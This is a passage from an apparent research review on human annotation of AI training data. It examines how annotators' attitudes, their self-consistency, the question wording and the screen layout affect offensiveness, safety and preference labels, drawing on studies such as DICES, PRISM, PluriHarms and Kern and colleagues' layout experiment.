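Much of the evidence on values comes from studies of people labelling offensive text. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. Participants then answered questions about their identity and attitudes, including those on a standard scale of racist beliefs.

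Attitudes predicted the ratings better than identity did. People who scored higher on racist beliefs tended to give the anti-Black posts lower racism ratings on average (correlation −0.57), as did people with more conservative politics (−0.44). People who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm tended to give them higher ratings (0.53). Women rated these posts as more racist than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation. Black participants found them slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly.

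A correlation of −0.57 means the belief scale accounts for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. It would account for less in single labels, because averaging over five posts removes some random error. In a second study, 173 annotators labelled 571 posts, with six people labelling each post, as in an ordinary labelling project. The link with racist beliefs was in the same direction and remained statistically significant, even though a single question replaced the full scale.

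Conservative participants and those who scored high for racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Being stricter or more lenient overall could not produce both results.

### Safety ratings in DICES and PRISM

The 350 DICES conversations came from people trying to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters in the United States to fill every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and three age groups, and later dropped 19 for poor work. Every rater judged every conversation, so differences between groups cannot come from one group seeing worse conversations.

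*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when they return. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The history of racist violence makes the difference easy to understand. But with groups this small, a gap this wide would appear by chance on a few per cent of conversations, and Homan and colleagues chose this one as an illustration.

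They also analysed a larger set of 1,340 conversations that includes these 350. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but some combinations did. East Asian women, for example, were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. That estimate is based on few people, since the data include only 24 Asian raters who were not South Asian.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers many more people, linking ratings from 1,500 participants in 75 countries to detailed personal profiles. Its British and American samples match the census. The participants held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. These conversations are closer to ordinary chatbot use than DICES, but they make groups harder to compare, because a difference in ratings may reflect what participants asked about as well as how they judged the answers.

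### How much of the variation demographics explain

In most studies, annotators' backgrounds predict their individual labels poorly, though group averages can still differ. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten sets of judgments about qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Annotators' characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation, while the text itself explained up to about 70%. By comparison, Americans' demographics, attitudes and behaviour together explained 72% of the variation in their choice for president in 2012.

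Other estimates are similar. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) attributes at most 8% of the variation in labels of sexist tweets to demographics. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied DICES and two other data sets and found that no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same item. Agreement between people within a group differed from agreement between people across groups by at most 3.1 percentage points.

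Even when group membership explains only a small share of the variation in labels, large panels from different groups can reach opposite majority labels. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large, call a response offensive. Group membership then explains only 4% of the variation in labels. Two people agree 52% of the time if they belong to the same group and 48% of the time if they don't. Yet the majority of a large panel from the first group would almost certainly label the response offensive, and the majority of a large panel from the second would almost certainly not. Wang and colleagues explain that adding annotators averages out individual quirks but not systematic differences between groups.

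Some apparent group effects may be differences between individuals. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) introduced the POPQUORN data set, whose annotators match the US population in sex, age and race, and reported effects of gender and age. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed its offensiveness ratings with a separate term for each annotator's usual rating level. No demographic characteristic then had a clear effect on its own. The 262 annotators in the reanalysis gave about 50 ratings each. Without that separate term, 50 ratings from one strict woman can count as 50 independent pieces of evidence that women are strict. However, the method pulls small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed some real ones.

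Combinations of annotator and item characteristics did have clear effects. In POPQUORN, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In D3CODE, an international set of toxicity ratings, women seemed to give higher ratings to posts containing slurs about prostitution. Maurer and colleagues also split the D3CODE annotators at random into two equal groups and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both groups, so any single effect needs confirmation.

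The analysis by Homan and colleagues shows how easily such models can make demographics look irrelevant. A model using only the identities of the rater and the conversation explained 58.8% of the variation. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. Demographics added little because the term for each rater already included whatever that person's background contributed.

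Personal characteristics matter more when the label records the annotator's own feelings. In *iNews* (2025), the content of news stories explained 13.1% of the variation in readers' emotional arousal. Adding readers' characteristics raised the figure to 28.6%, and modelling each reader individually raised it to 31.7%.

### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

Before a project averages the answers of different groups, it needs some assurance that the question works the same way for all of them, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of the methods, defines it for a single item as people with the same level of the trait being measured being equally likely to give each answer, whatever their group. The groups' overall rates may still differ. If parents are more sensitive to harm than other people, they will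 mark more responses as unsafe even when every question works the same way for both groups.

A common model makes the definition precise. Let θ be an annotator's general sensitivity to harm. The probability that they mark a particular response as unsafe is

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the threshold for that response, and a is how closely the answers track sensitivity. Two annotators with θ = 1 are equally sensitive to harm in general, but if a = 1 and the item's threshold is 0 for one annotator's group and 2 for the other's, their probabilities of giving that response are 0.73 and 0.27.

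A test for differential item functioning looks for such gaps:

1. Researchers choose anchor items, which they have reason to believe work alike for every group.
2. They use the anchor items to estimate each annotator's standing on the trait.
3. They compare annotators from different groups who have the same standing, and check whether group membership still helps to predict their answers to the item under test.

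Suppose two groups are equally likely to call answers to factual questions helpful. If 70% of one group and 40% of the other call a sympathetic but uninformative reply helpful, the test would flag that item. The flagged item may still be fair, so someone has to read it and work out why the groups responded differently.

Without anchor items, a group that is stricter about everything would look the same as a group that is more sensitive to harm. Badly chosen anchors can also hide faulty items or make sound ones look faulty (*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, 2021). The test requires many people to label the same items, as they did for DICES but not for most preference data sets.

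A question can work differently across groups in more than one way. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) examined four US surveys and found that the items generally tracked the underlying trait equally well for Black and White respondents, but the groups' thresholds differed, so comparing their raw averages could be misleading. In hate-speech labelling, *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) compared people above and below the age of 33. The items tracked the trait equally well in both groups and had the same baseline, but the amount of random error differed. This is a milder problem, because group averages can still be comparable when one group's answers are noisier.

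Annotators who read "helpful" differently may not divide by age, race or gender. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) instead infers the groups from patterns in people's answers. This is harder than comparing known groups, because the model must estimate both who belongs to each group and which items the groups read differently.

Checking whether annotators repeat their own answers would not reveal the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as informative will choose response A every time and look like an ideal annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend tests for differential item functioning, or interviews about how annotators understand the criteria. There is some evidence that annotators have stable habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) analysed the written explanations people gave for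 their labels, then shuffled the annotators' identities among the explanations for each item 5,000 times. In one data set, 15 of 20 features of the explanations varied more between the real annotators than between the shuffled ones, and in another 18 did, though most of the differences were small.

### Whether the majority should decide

Supporters of majority labels assume that each item has one correct label and that a vote filters out individual mistakes. A majority label also gives the developer a single standard for training and testing.

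But the majority label also depends on who is on the panel. At the rates in the lynching conversation, a majority of three randomly chosen White raters would call it unsafe about 30% of the time, compared with about 78% for three Black raters. Larger panels would make each group's majority label more predictable without bringing the two groups closer together. A representative panel would not solve the problem either. If it were 85% White and 15% Black, about 41% of its members would call the conversation unsafe, and the majority label would usually be "safe".

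Xu and colleagues argue that variation in labels reflects the diversity of human values and is worth preserving for its own sake. Maurer and colleagues argue that if women consistently judge certain posts differently, combining everyone's labels should not erase that difference.

The main difficulty with this position is that a minority label does not always reflect a minority viewpoint. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from mistakes, poor task design and low-quality items in the DICES dataset. If a few people misread "helpful" because the question is unclear, keeping their votes keeps those errors in the data. Even sincere views do not all deserve the same influence. In the study by Sap and colleagues, participants who scored high for racist beliefs saw less racism in anti-Black posts, and a developer may reasonably decide that a hate-speech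 filter should not follow their judgements.

Xu and colleagues suggest a compromise for AI systems that must reach one decision. The system could record the minority's reasons, as courts do when they publish dissenting opinions alongside a binding majority ruling. This keeps the minority's arguments available, though the majority still determines what the system does.

The more plausible position depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll arrange tasks on a scale of subjectivity. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, and a majority vote is a sensible way to find it. Image classification with clear guidelines is mostly similar, although some pictures are ambiguous. Identifying sexist or political language draws on annotators' experiences and beliefs, so the spread of labels is part of the result.

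Preference labelling includes questions with a single answer, such as which response gives the correct dose of a medicine, and questions that may not have one, such as which response is more comforting. For safety labels, the majority view of trained annotators can approximate a written policy that defines "unsafe", but it discards minority views when the aim is to learn what different users consider unsafe. Statistical tests can help show whether a set of labels fits one shared truth or several, but only if the project has kept each person's labels. The HelpSteer2 dataset, for example, originally contained only the average of its annotators' scores, and the individual scores were released later.

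## When the same annotator judges the same item twice

Annotators who see the same item again do not always give it the same label. How often an annotator repeats the earlier label is their self-consistency. Every claim about the effects of expertise, background or screen design needs this rate as a baseline, since some labels would have changed even with the same person and the same screen.

### Self-consistency as a baseline

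Suppose two annotators agree on 63% of pairs. It is tempting to attribute the other 37% to differences between them. But the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* favoured the same response in only 68% of the comparisons they repeated. If an annotator leans towards one response in every pair and departs from that leaning at random with probability e, self-consistency equals 1 − 2e(1 − e), the same formula as for agreement between annotators. A self-consistency of 68% therefore gives e = 20%. Two annotators with this error rate would agree on only 68% of pairs even if they had identical leanings. Where their leanings are opposite, they agree only when exactly one of them departs from their own, which happens 32% of the time. If their leanings differ on a share d of the pairs, then

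agreement = 0.68(1 − d) + 0.32d = 0.68 − 0.36d

Agreement of 63% gives d = 0.14, so the annotators have a stable difference on about 14% of pairs. Most of their disagreement comes from each person's inconsistency.

The same reasoning applies to interface changes. If 35% of annotators change their choice when they judge an item again on a new interface, and 32% change it when the interface stays the same, only the three-point difference is evidence that the interface matters. A shift in one direction is clearer evidence, because random reversals go both ways and leave each response's share of the votes roughly unchanged.

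*How Humans Help LLMs* describes repeated labels as a way of using annotators as their own experts. The same person gives both labels, so differences between annotators cannot affect the comparison.

### How self-consistency varies with the task

Annotators can be almost perfectly self-consistent on some tasks. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert, who was also the author, labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents, which repeat many stock phrases. When the same phrase came up weeks or months later, the expert gave it the same part-of-speech tags 99.3% of the time. The author treats this figure as an upper bound because stock phrases are the easiest material to label consistently.

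Self-consistency also varies between people doing the same task. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), an instructor and several students scored the same answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The instructor's self-consistency was 0.82 on a version of kappa that gives more weight to larger differences in score. The 95% confidence interval for the least consistent student was 0.46 to 0.68.

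An annotator can be consistent on one part of a task and inconsistent on another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each segment. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The study involved only one reader and an unusually interpretive task, but it suggests that projects should measure self-consistency separately for each question annotators answer.

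The choice of statistic also matters, because an average can hide large changes in individual ratings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on three five-point scales and saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in the opposite order. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points. An average of 0.33 could mean that a third of the ratings moved by one point, or that one in twelve moved by four points, from one end of the scale to the other, which would be far more worrying.

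### Similar items in PRISM and PluriHarms

Few preference data sets contain deliberate repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for near-repeats in the PRISM conversation ratings and in PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts are. Both use scales that run up to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the score changes within annotators.

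By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

However, many of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs were not true repeats. Only 65 had identical responses, and only 44 of those came from the same model both times. In the other 71 pairs, the responses differed at least slightly, so a different score may have been reasonable.

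A much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs gave an inconsistency rate of 54.9%, but the pairs seem to be matched on prompts alone. PRISM participants scored several models' replies to the same opening message, so many of the differences probably reflect reply quality. If the rate measured self-inconsistency, it should have been higher for less similar prompts, but it was slightly lower, at 51.6%, for prompts with a similarity between 0.6 and 0.9.

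The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Its 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of those pairs differed in how harmful they were. In one of these pairs, one prompt asked for a more graphic description of animal cruelty than the other. In about 106 comparisons, the annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as Ghafouri and colleagues thought they should. The 35.7% still includes these as inconsistencies.

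The three pairs that made the same request in different words give a fairer estimate. On these, 29% of comparisons differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Two of the pairs also show why the direction of a change matters:

- **Reverse-engineering an app for security research:** 22% of annotators gave the two wordings scores more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. The individual changes cancelled out.
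- **Overriding safety controls in a nuclear reactor:** 24% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Many annotators leaned the same way.

The reactor prompts may not be quite equivalent, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown. If they are equivalent, the wording created a systematic bias.

### Four explanations for a changed rating

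Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 PRISM pairs that involved the same prompt, response and model into four categories:

| Category | Explanation | Example | Cases | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to give an answer | A reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the rating cautiously |
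| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the response or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view that has not yet settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Use the rating for training |

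The idea that people answer without having an attitude comes from research on public opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, and concluded that many of them had no stable opinion. Psychologists later argued that people often build their preferences when asked. On this view, an annotator might first see the reply about Kanye West as balanced and later as evasive.

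A constructed preference can still be useful. Someone who chooses response A 75% of the time may weakly prefer it, and Ghafouri and colleagues consider it defensible to train on such a preference. But if those were the times A appeared first, the person may simply prefer whichever response comes first.

The taxonomy is a helpful list of possibilities, but the counts are weak evidence of how common each one is. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the cases give no rate for ratings in general. They also assigned a case to "no attitude" mainly when they could not think of a plausible preference behind the ratings, which partly built in the result that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges ended up there. The person who rated the greeting 10, 50 and 100 might have been careless, or might have compared it with different replies each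 time.

The paper is mainly about value judgments, but only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political content, while 26 were routine exchanges or factual questions. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many consistent pairs there were of each kind, so we cannot tell from these numbers whether people are less consistent about values.

### Whether removing inconsistent annotators corrects an error

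To study the effect on harm labels, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a different measure, since PluriHarms has no repeats. They grouped its prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same size

The random sets come from the same annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

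The half of the annotators with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and an annotator's ratio correlated at −0.65 with their mean rating. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts. That figure may combine two counts from their detailed results. In simulated panels of five, 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half took part, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be about 11%, and the two counts together would be 18.7%.

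In either case, changing a label does not necessarily correct it. For example, two annotators might rate a theme's five prompts, which range from mild to severe. A strict annotator gives 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, a variance of 14. A more lenient one gives 10, 20, 80, 15 and 90, a variance of 1,196. If random sets of each person's ratings have a variance of about 1,200, the ratios of theme variance to random variance are 0.01 and 1.0. Yet each annotator might repeat their own ratings exactly a month later. Removing the lenient annotator would leave a stricter panel that draws fewer distinctions.

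Random error could also produce the correlation. On a scale that ends at 100, an error in rating an extremely harmful prompt can only lower the score. Someone who would normally give 100 but picks a random score one time in five would average about 90. Removing that person would bring the panel's average closer to what it would be without random errors.

Ratings of harmless prompts could help separate the two explanations. These ratings are already near the bottom of the scale, so random errors should raise them, but leniency should not. Without that comparison, it seems more likely that filtering selected a stricter group, because the ratio does not test whether annotators repeat their own ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether filtering on this measure would improve a reward model.

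Projects could not easily screen out these annotators in advance either. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the ratio for 97 annotators from their demographics, politics, religion, social media use and psychological traits, and found no moderate or large effects. In their model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variation and differences between annotators for only about 11%. Many people therefore have high ratios on some themes and low ratios on others, so excluding a person would also discard ratings that are consistent by this measure.

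### Explanations for choices that people did not make

Asking annotators to explain a choice may cost less than asking them to choose again, but this check could fail if they don't notice that they are explaining the wrong choice. Wu (2026) tested people for this failure, known in psychology as choice blindness, in *Aligning to Illusions*.

Fifty crowd workers each chose the better response in 20 pairs of AI responses. After half of the choices, participants saw a single response on a new page, were told they had chosen it, and were asked why. In four of the 20 trials, the page showed the response they had rejected. Only 11 participants ever pointed out the swap, in a total of 18 of these 200 trials (9%).

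In one case, a participant chose a response that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page showed the response they had not chosen, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The experiment is good evidence that a plausible explanation for a label does not confirm it. It also suggests that a confirmation page would catch few accidental clicks if it showed only the selected response.

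Wu's human experiment provides much less evidence about the original choices, because participants never compared the same pair again and nobody knows how many would have chosen the same response. A person can have a clear preference and still forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked, especially when the other text is no longer visible. Wu lists the stability of preferences over time as a question for future work. Wu also measured how swapped training labels affect reward models, but the human experiment provides no estimate of how many labels in real data are wrong.

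The explanations themselves suggest that many participants retained something of their first judgment:

| Content of the explanation | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Matched the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the response shown after the swap | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

In 62% of the 111 undetected trials with a traceable explanation, the explanation matched the original choice. Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have stayed silent because they assumed that the page had a fault or that complaining would delay their payment. The AI raters who did the initial coding counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly mentioned it, so the 91% is a better measure of how often people didn't object than of how often they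 didn't notice.

### Hidden repeats

The direct way to measure self-consistency is to repeat some items without telling the annotator. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, did this when studying a phrase that language models overuse. Two researchers labelled 1,000 sentences from scientific papers according to whether the phrase annoyed them. In each of two batches, 40 early sentences came up again later under new identifiers, mixed in with the rest. One annotator gave the same label on 76% of the 80 repeats and the other on 84%.

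The two annotators agreed with each other on 73.6% of sentences. The first annotator's 76% self-agreement has a margin of error of about nine points, so they were not clearly more consistent with themselves than with their colleague. But both labelled most sentences acceptable, which makes high overall agreement easy to reach. Of the 138 sentences that annoyed at least one of them, only 19 annoyed both, and Zamaraeva and colleagues report that each annotator was far more consistent with their own earlier "annoying" labels. Projects should therefore report self-consistency for rare labels separately. The repeats always came later, so some changed labels may also reflect drift in an annotator's standards over the session.

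Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That many repeats can catch someone who guesses but can't reliably rank competent annotators. Suppose a project requires matching choices on at least 15 of 20 repeated pairs. Someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of passing, but someone whose true self-consistency is 80% has a 20% chance of failing. With 100 repeats, the margin of error on the second person's self-consistency falls from about 18 percentage points to 8.

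Repeating items adds a modest cost. In an example by Ghafouri and colleagues, five annotators each label 2,000 items at $0.50 per label. Repeating 5% of the items gives 100 repeats per person and adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

Reversing the two responses on half of the repeated pairs helps reveal position bias. An annotator who always clicks on the left would look perfectly consistent if the positions never changed, but would contradict themselves on every reversed pair. Pairs of identical responses, which *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* also included, provide a separate check on attention.

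### Memory of the first answer

An annotator who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Suppose an annotator would match their first answer on 70% of repeated items without memory, but remembers and copies it on 40% of them. They would then match on 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82% of repeats, and the formula 1 − 2e(1 − e) would give an error rate e of 10% instead of the correct figure of about 18%. Distinctive items are easier to remember, and paying annotators for consistency, which *How Humans Help LLMs* considers, would give them a reason to try to remember their answers.

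A longer gap reduces this problem but also gives people time to change their judgements for good reasons. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studied how annotators' competence developed by having them label the same texts before and after a large annotation task. After such a task, someone might change a label because they have learned to apply the criteria properly, and counting that change as noise would penalise them for improving. If experts reviewed the changed items without knowing which label came first and clearly preferred the later labels, that would suggest learning.

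Repeating some items after a short gap and others after a long one would also help. If self-consistency is much higher after an hour than after two weeks, memory may have raised the first figure or the annotator's standards may have shifted. A shift in standards should move most labels the same way, while random changes should go in both directions about equally often.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes checking whether an annotator's comparisons are consistent with each other, instead of repeating items exactly. An annotator who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Remembering one answer helps less because each comparison is new. But the test is less sensitive, because three random choices contradict each other only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a repeated pair. An annotator who always chose the longest response would also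 pass every time.

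## How the question format and screen layout change labels

Hidden repeats measure how often people change a label when the task stays the same. A project can also change the task, for example by rewording the question or splitting one screen into two. Each version of the screen is called an interface condition.

Survey researchers have studied such effects for decades. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) cite a well-known example in which answers depended on whether people were asked if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. They also note that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording than factual ones, and that respondents often settle for a good enough answer instead of weighing every option. Preference labelling often asks for opinions, hundreds of times in a row, so it is likely to have both problems.

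The main features of a labelling screen can each change what an annotator does:

| Feature | What the annotator may do differently |
|---|---|
| Question wording | Judge by another standard, such as accuracy instead of enjoyment |
| Instructions | Overlook flaws that the guidelines call minor and look for others |
| Response scale | Give two slightly different responses the same score because the scale has few steps |
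| Tie option | Call a close pair equal, or guess if the screen does not allow it |
| Several questions on one screen | Tick the first label that fits and move on |
| Order of questions about one item | Use the first question to register any objection, then answer the second more narrowly |
| Highlighting | Compare the marked words and skim the rest |
| Displayed metadata, such as length or a score | Use the number as a shortcut |

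The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

### Five ways to ask about the same tweets

Kern and colleagues ran the most careful experiment on screen layout. In late 2022, they recruited 917 crowd workers in the United States to label 3,000 English-language tweets. Each annotator read definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, then labelled up to 50 tweets under one of five randomly assigned conditions. Each tweet received labels from three annotators in each condition.

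| Condition | What the annotator does | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ticks hate speech, offensive language, both or neither on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Answers about hate speech, then about offensive language on the next screen | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Answers about offensive language, then about hate speech on the next screen | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Labels all the tweets for hate speech, then all of them again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
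| E | Labels all the tweets for offensive language, then all of them again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators in condition A applied each label less often than annotators in the other conditions. They applied a total of 78 labels per 100 tweets, compared with between 87 and 91 in the other conditions. Some annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, although the screen allowed both. Kern and colleagues also suggest that seeing the two categories side by side led people to exaggerate the distinction between them. The order of the options may also have had an effect, because hate speech always came first in the list. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and Kern and colleagues say they should have included a sixth condition with the options reversed. They suspect A is the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks.

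The order of the two questions mattered less. In B, where the hate-speech question came first, annotators marked 1.4 percentage points more tweets as hate speech than in C, but the rates of offensive language were almost identical. The second result does not fit well with one possible explanation of the first, that annotators who dislike a tweet say yes to whichever question comes first and then feel less need to object again. The larger gap between D and E in offensive language could reflect tiredness in the second pass as well as question order.

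Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point difference as statistically significant, with a t-statistic of 5.93. The evidence looks weaker from the published counts. With about 9,000 labels in each condition, the difference would have a standard error of roughly 0.7 points if all the labels were independent. Using the same tweets in both conditions should reduce that error somewhat, but labels from the same annotator tend to be correlated, which should increase it. The 6.7-point gap in hate speech between A and D is much harder to attribute to chance.

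An earlier experiment gives a partly different picture. Kern and colleagues summarise the results of Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling through Social Science Insights*, who compared one combined screen with two separate screens in each order:

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 40.0% | 41.3% |
| Hate speech first | 35.4% | 46.6% |
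| Offensive language first | 33.8% | 39.3% |

In both experiments, annotators marked more tweets as hate speech when that question came first, though the difference shrank from 7.3 points in 2022 to 1.4 in the later study. When annotators answered both questions about one tweet before moving to the next, they did not mark more tweets as offensive in either experiment when the offensive language question came first. They did so only in the later study's conditions D and E, where they went through all the tweets once for each question. Putting both questions on one screen produced the highest rate of offensive language in 2022 but the lowest in the later study, so a project cannot assume that this layout will lower the rates, though it may change them.

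The size of the effects also depends on which tweets are labeled. Kern and colleagues deliberately chose many that earlier annotators had found difficult, and those annotators had disagreed on 64% of the sample. Layout can influence the labeling of a contested tweet more than that of an obvious one, so an ordinary sample might show smaller differences.

### Models trained on one screen and tested on another

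Kern and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each condition. They used BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt for classification, with 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. They tested every model on the labels from all five conditions and averaged the results over ten training runs.

Models tested on labels from their own condition had no consistent advantage over models from other conditions. An advantage might be expected because the training and test labels would share the same bias.

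The layout still affected the results. On a test set that combined all five conditions, models trained on A had a balanced accuracy of 77.2% for offensive language, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for models trained on the other conditions. (Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on positive and negative labels.) The models also scored below average for offensive language when the test labels came from A, but scored highest for hate speech on those labels. When Kern and colleagues measured how well the models ranked the tweets, the choice of test labels made more difference than the choice of training labels. A developer who tests a model on labels from only one screen could therefore wrongly attribute that screen's effects to the model.

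Comparing the labels with the models' predictions helps to separate random error from a lasting effect of the layout. For offensive language, the majority labels from conditions B to E agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 to 0.74. Predictions from the models trained on those labels agreed more closely, at 0.86 to 0.90, presumably because training on thousands of labels averaged out much of the random error. But predictions from the model trained on A's labels agreed with the others at only 0.68 to 0.75, so training did not remove the difference between A and the other layouts.

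For hate speech, the majority labels agreed less well, at 0.48 to 0.60. The predictions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84, and A did not stand out. It is hard to say how much of the label disagreement comes from the layouts, because Kern and colleagues do not report how well two groups of three annotators would agree on the same screen.

Kern and colleagues describe two ways to interpret these effects. If each tweet has one correct label, differences between layouts are label noise. If the labels from different layouts are equally valid, changing the layout changes the concept that the model learns. It may be impossible to decide between these interpretations for hate speech, where people disagree about the concept. They therefore recommend documenting the screen in detail and have published their labels for others to analyse.

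### Ratings and direct comparisons

Annotators can rate each response separately or compare two responses directly. The two formats give the same preference if a person who gives response A a 6 and response B a 4 also chooses A over B.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group of 13 crowd workers rated the responses separately from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared them in pairs, with the option of calling them equal. Bansal and colleagues combined the judgments of three annotators in each format, converted the ratings into preferences and checked whether the results matched:

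| Result in the two formats | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% |
| Tie in the comparisons only | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The formats therefore disagreed on about 59% of pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for an AI annotator, but its detailed results swap the two figures.) In most of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners on only 14.2% of pairs, though that is about a third of the pairs on which both produced a winner.

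Part of this gap would exist even if every annotator had a single, stable opinion. Someone who thinks response A is worth 5.7 and response B is worth 6.3 would rate both 6 on a seven-point scale, but would choose B in a direct comparison. About 80% of the ratings that Bansal and colleagues collected were above 4, so most responses shared the top three scores. Rounding averages can also create ties. When measuring agreement, Bansal and colleagues averaged three ratings and rounded the result to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 5.67 and 6.33 would both have become 6.

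A coarse scale cannot explain the 17.5% of pairs that received different ratings but tied in the comparison. These cases may reflect random errors in the ratings or differences between the two groups of annotators. Bansal and colleagues did not have two groups compare the same pairs in the same format, so they had no direct baseline for the 59%.

The paper contains a rough baseline. A fourth annotator's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side chose a tie. Scored the same way, the rating and comparison formats agreed 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45%). By this measure, people using different formats agreed about as often as people using the same one. The baseline is slightly too low because it involves one person's choice, while each format's result combines three people's judgments and should be more stable. Changing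 the format probably had an effect, but a much smaller one than the 59% disagreement between formats suggests.

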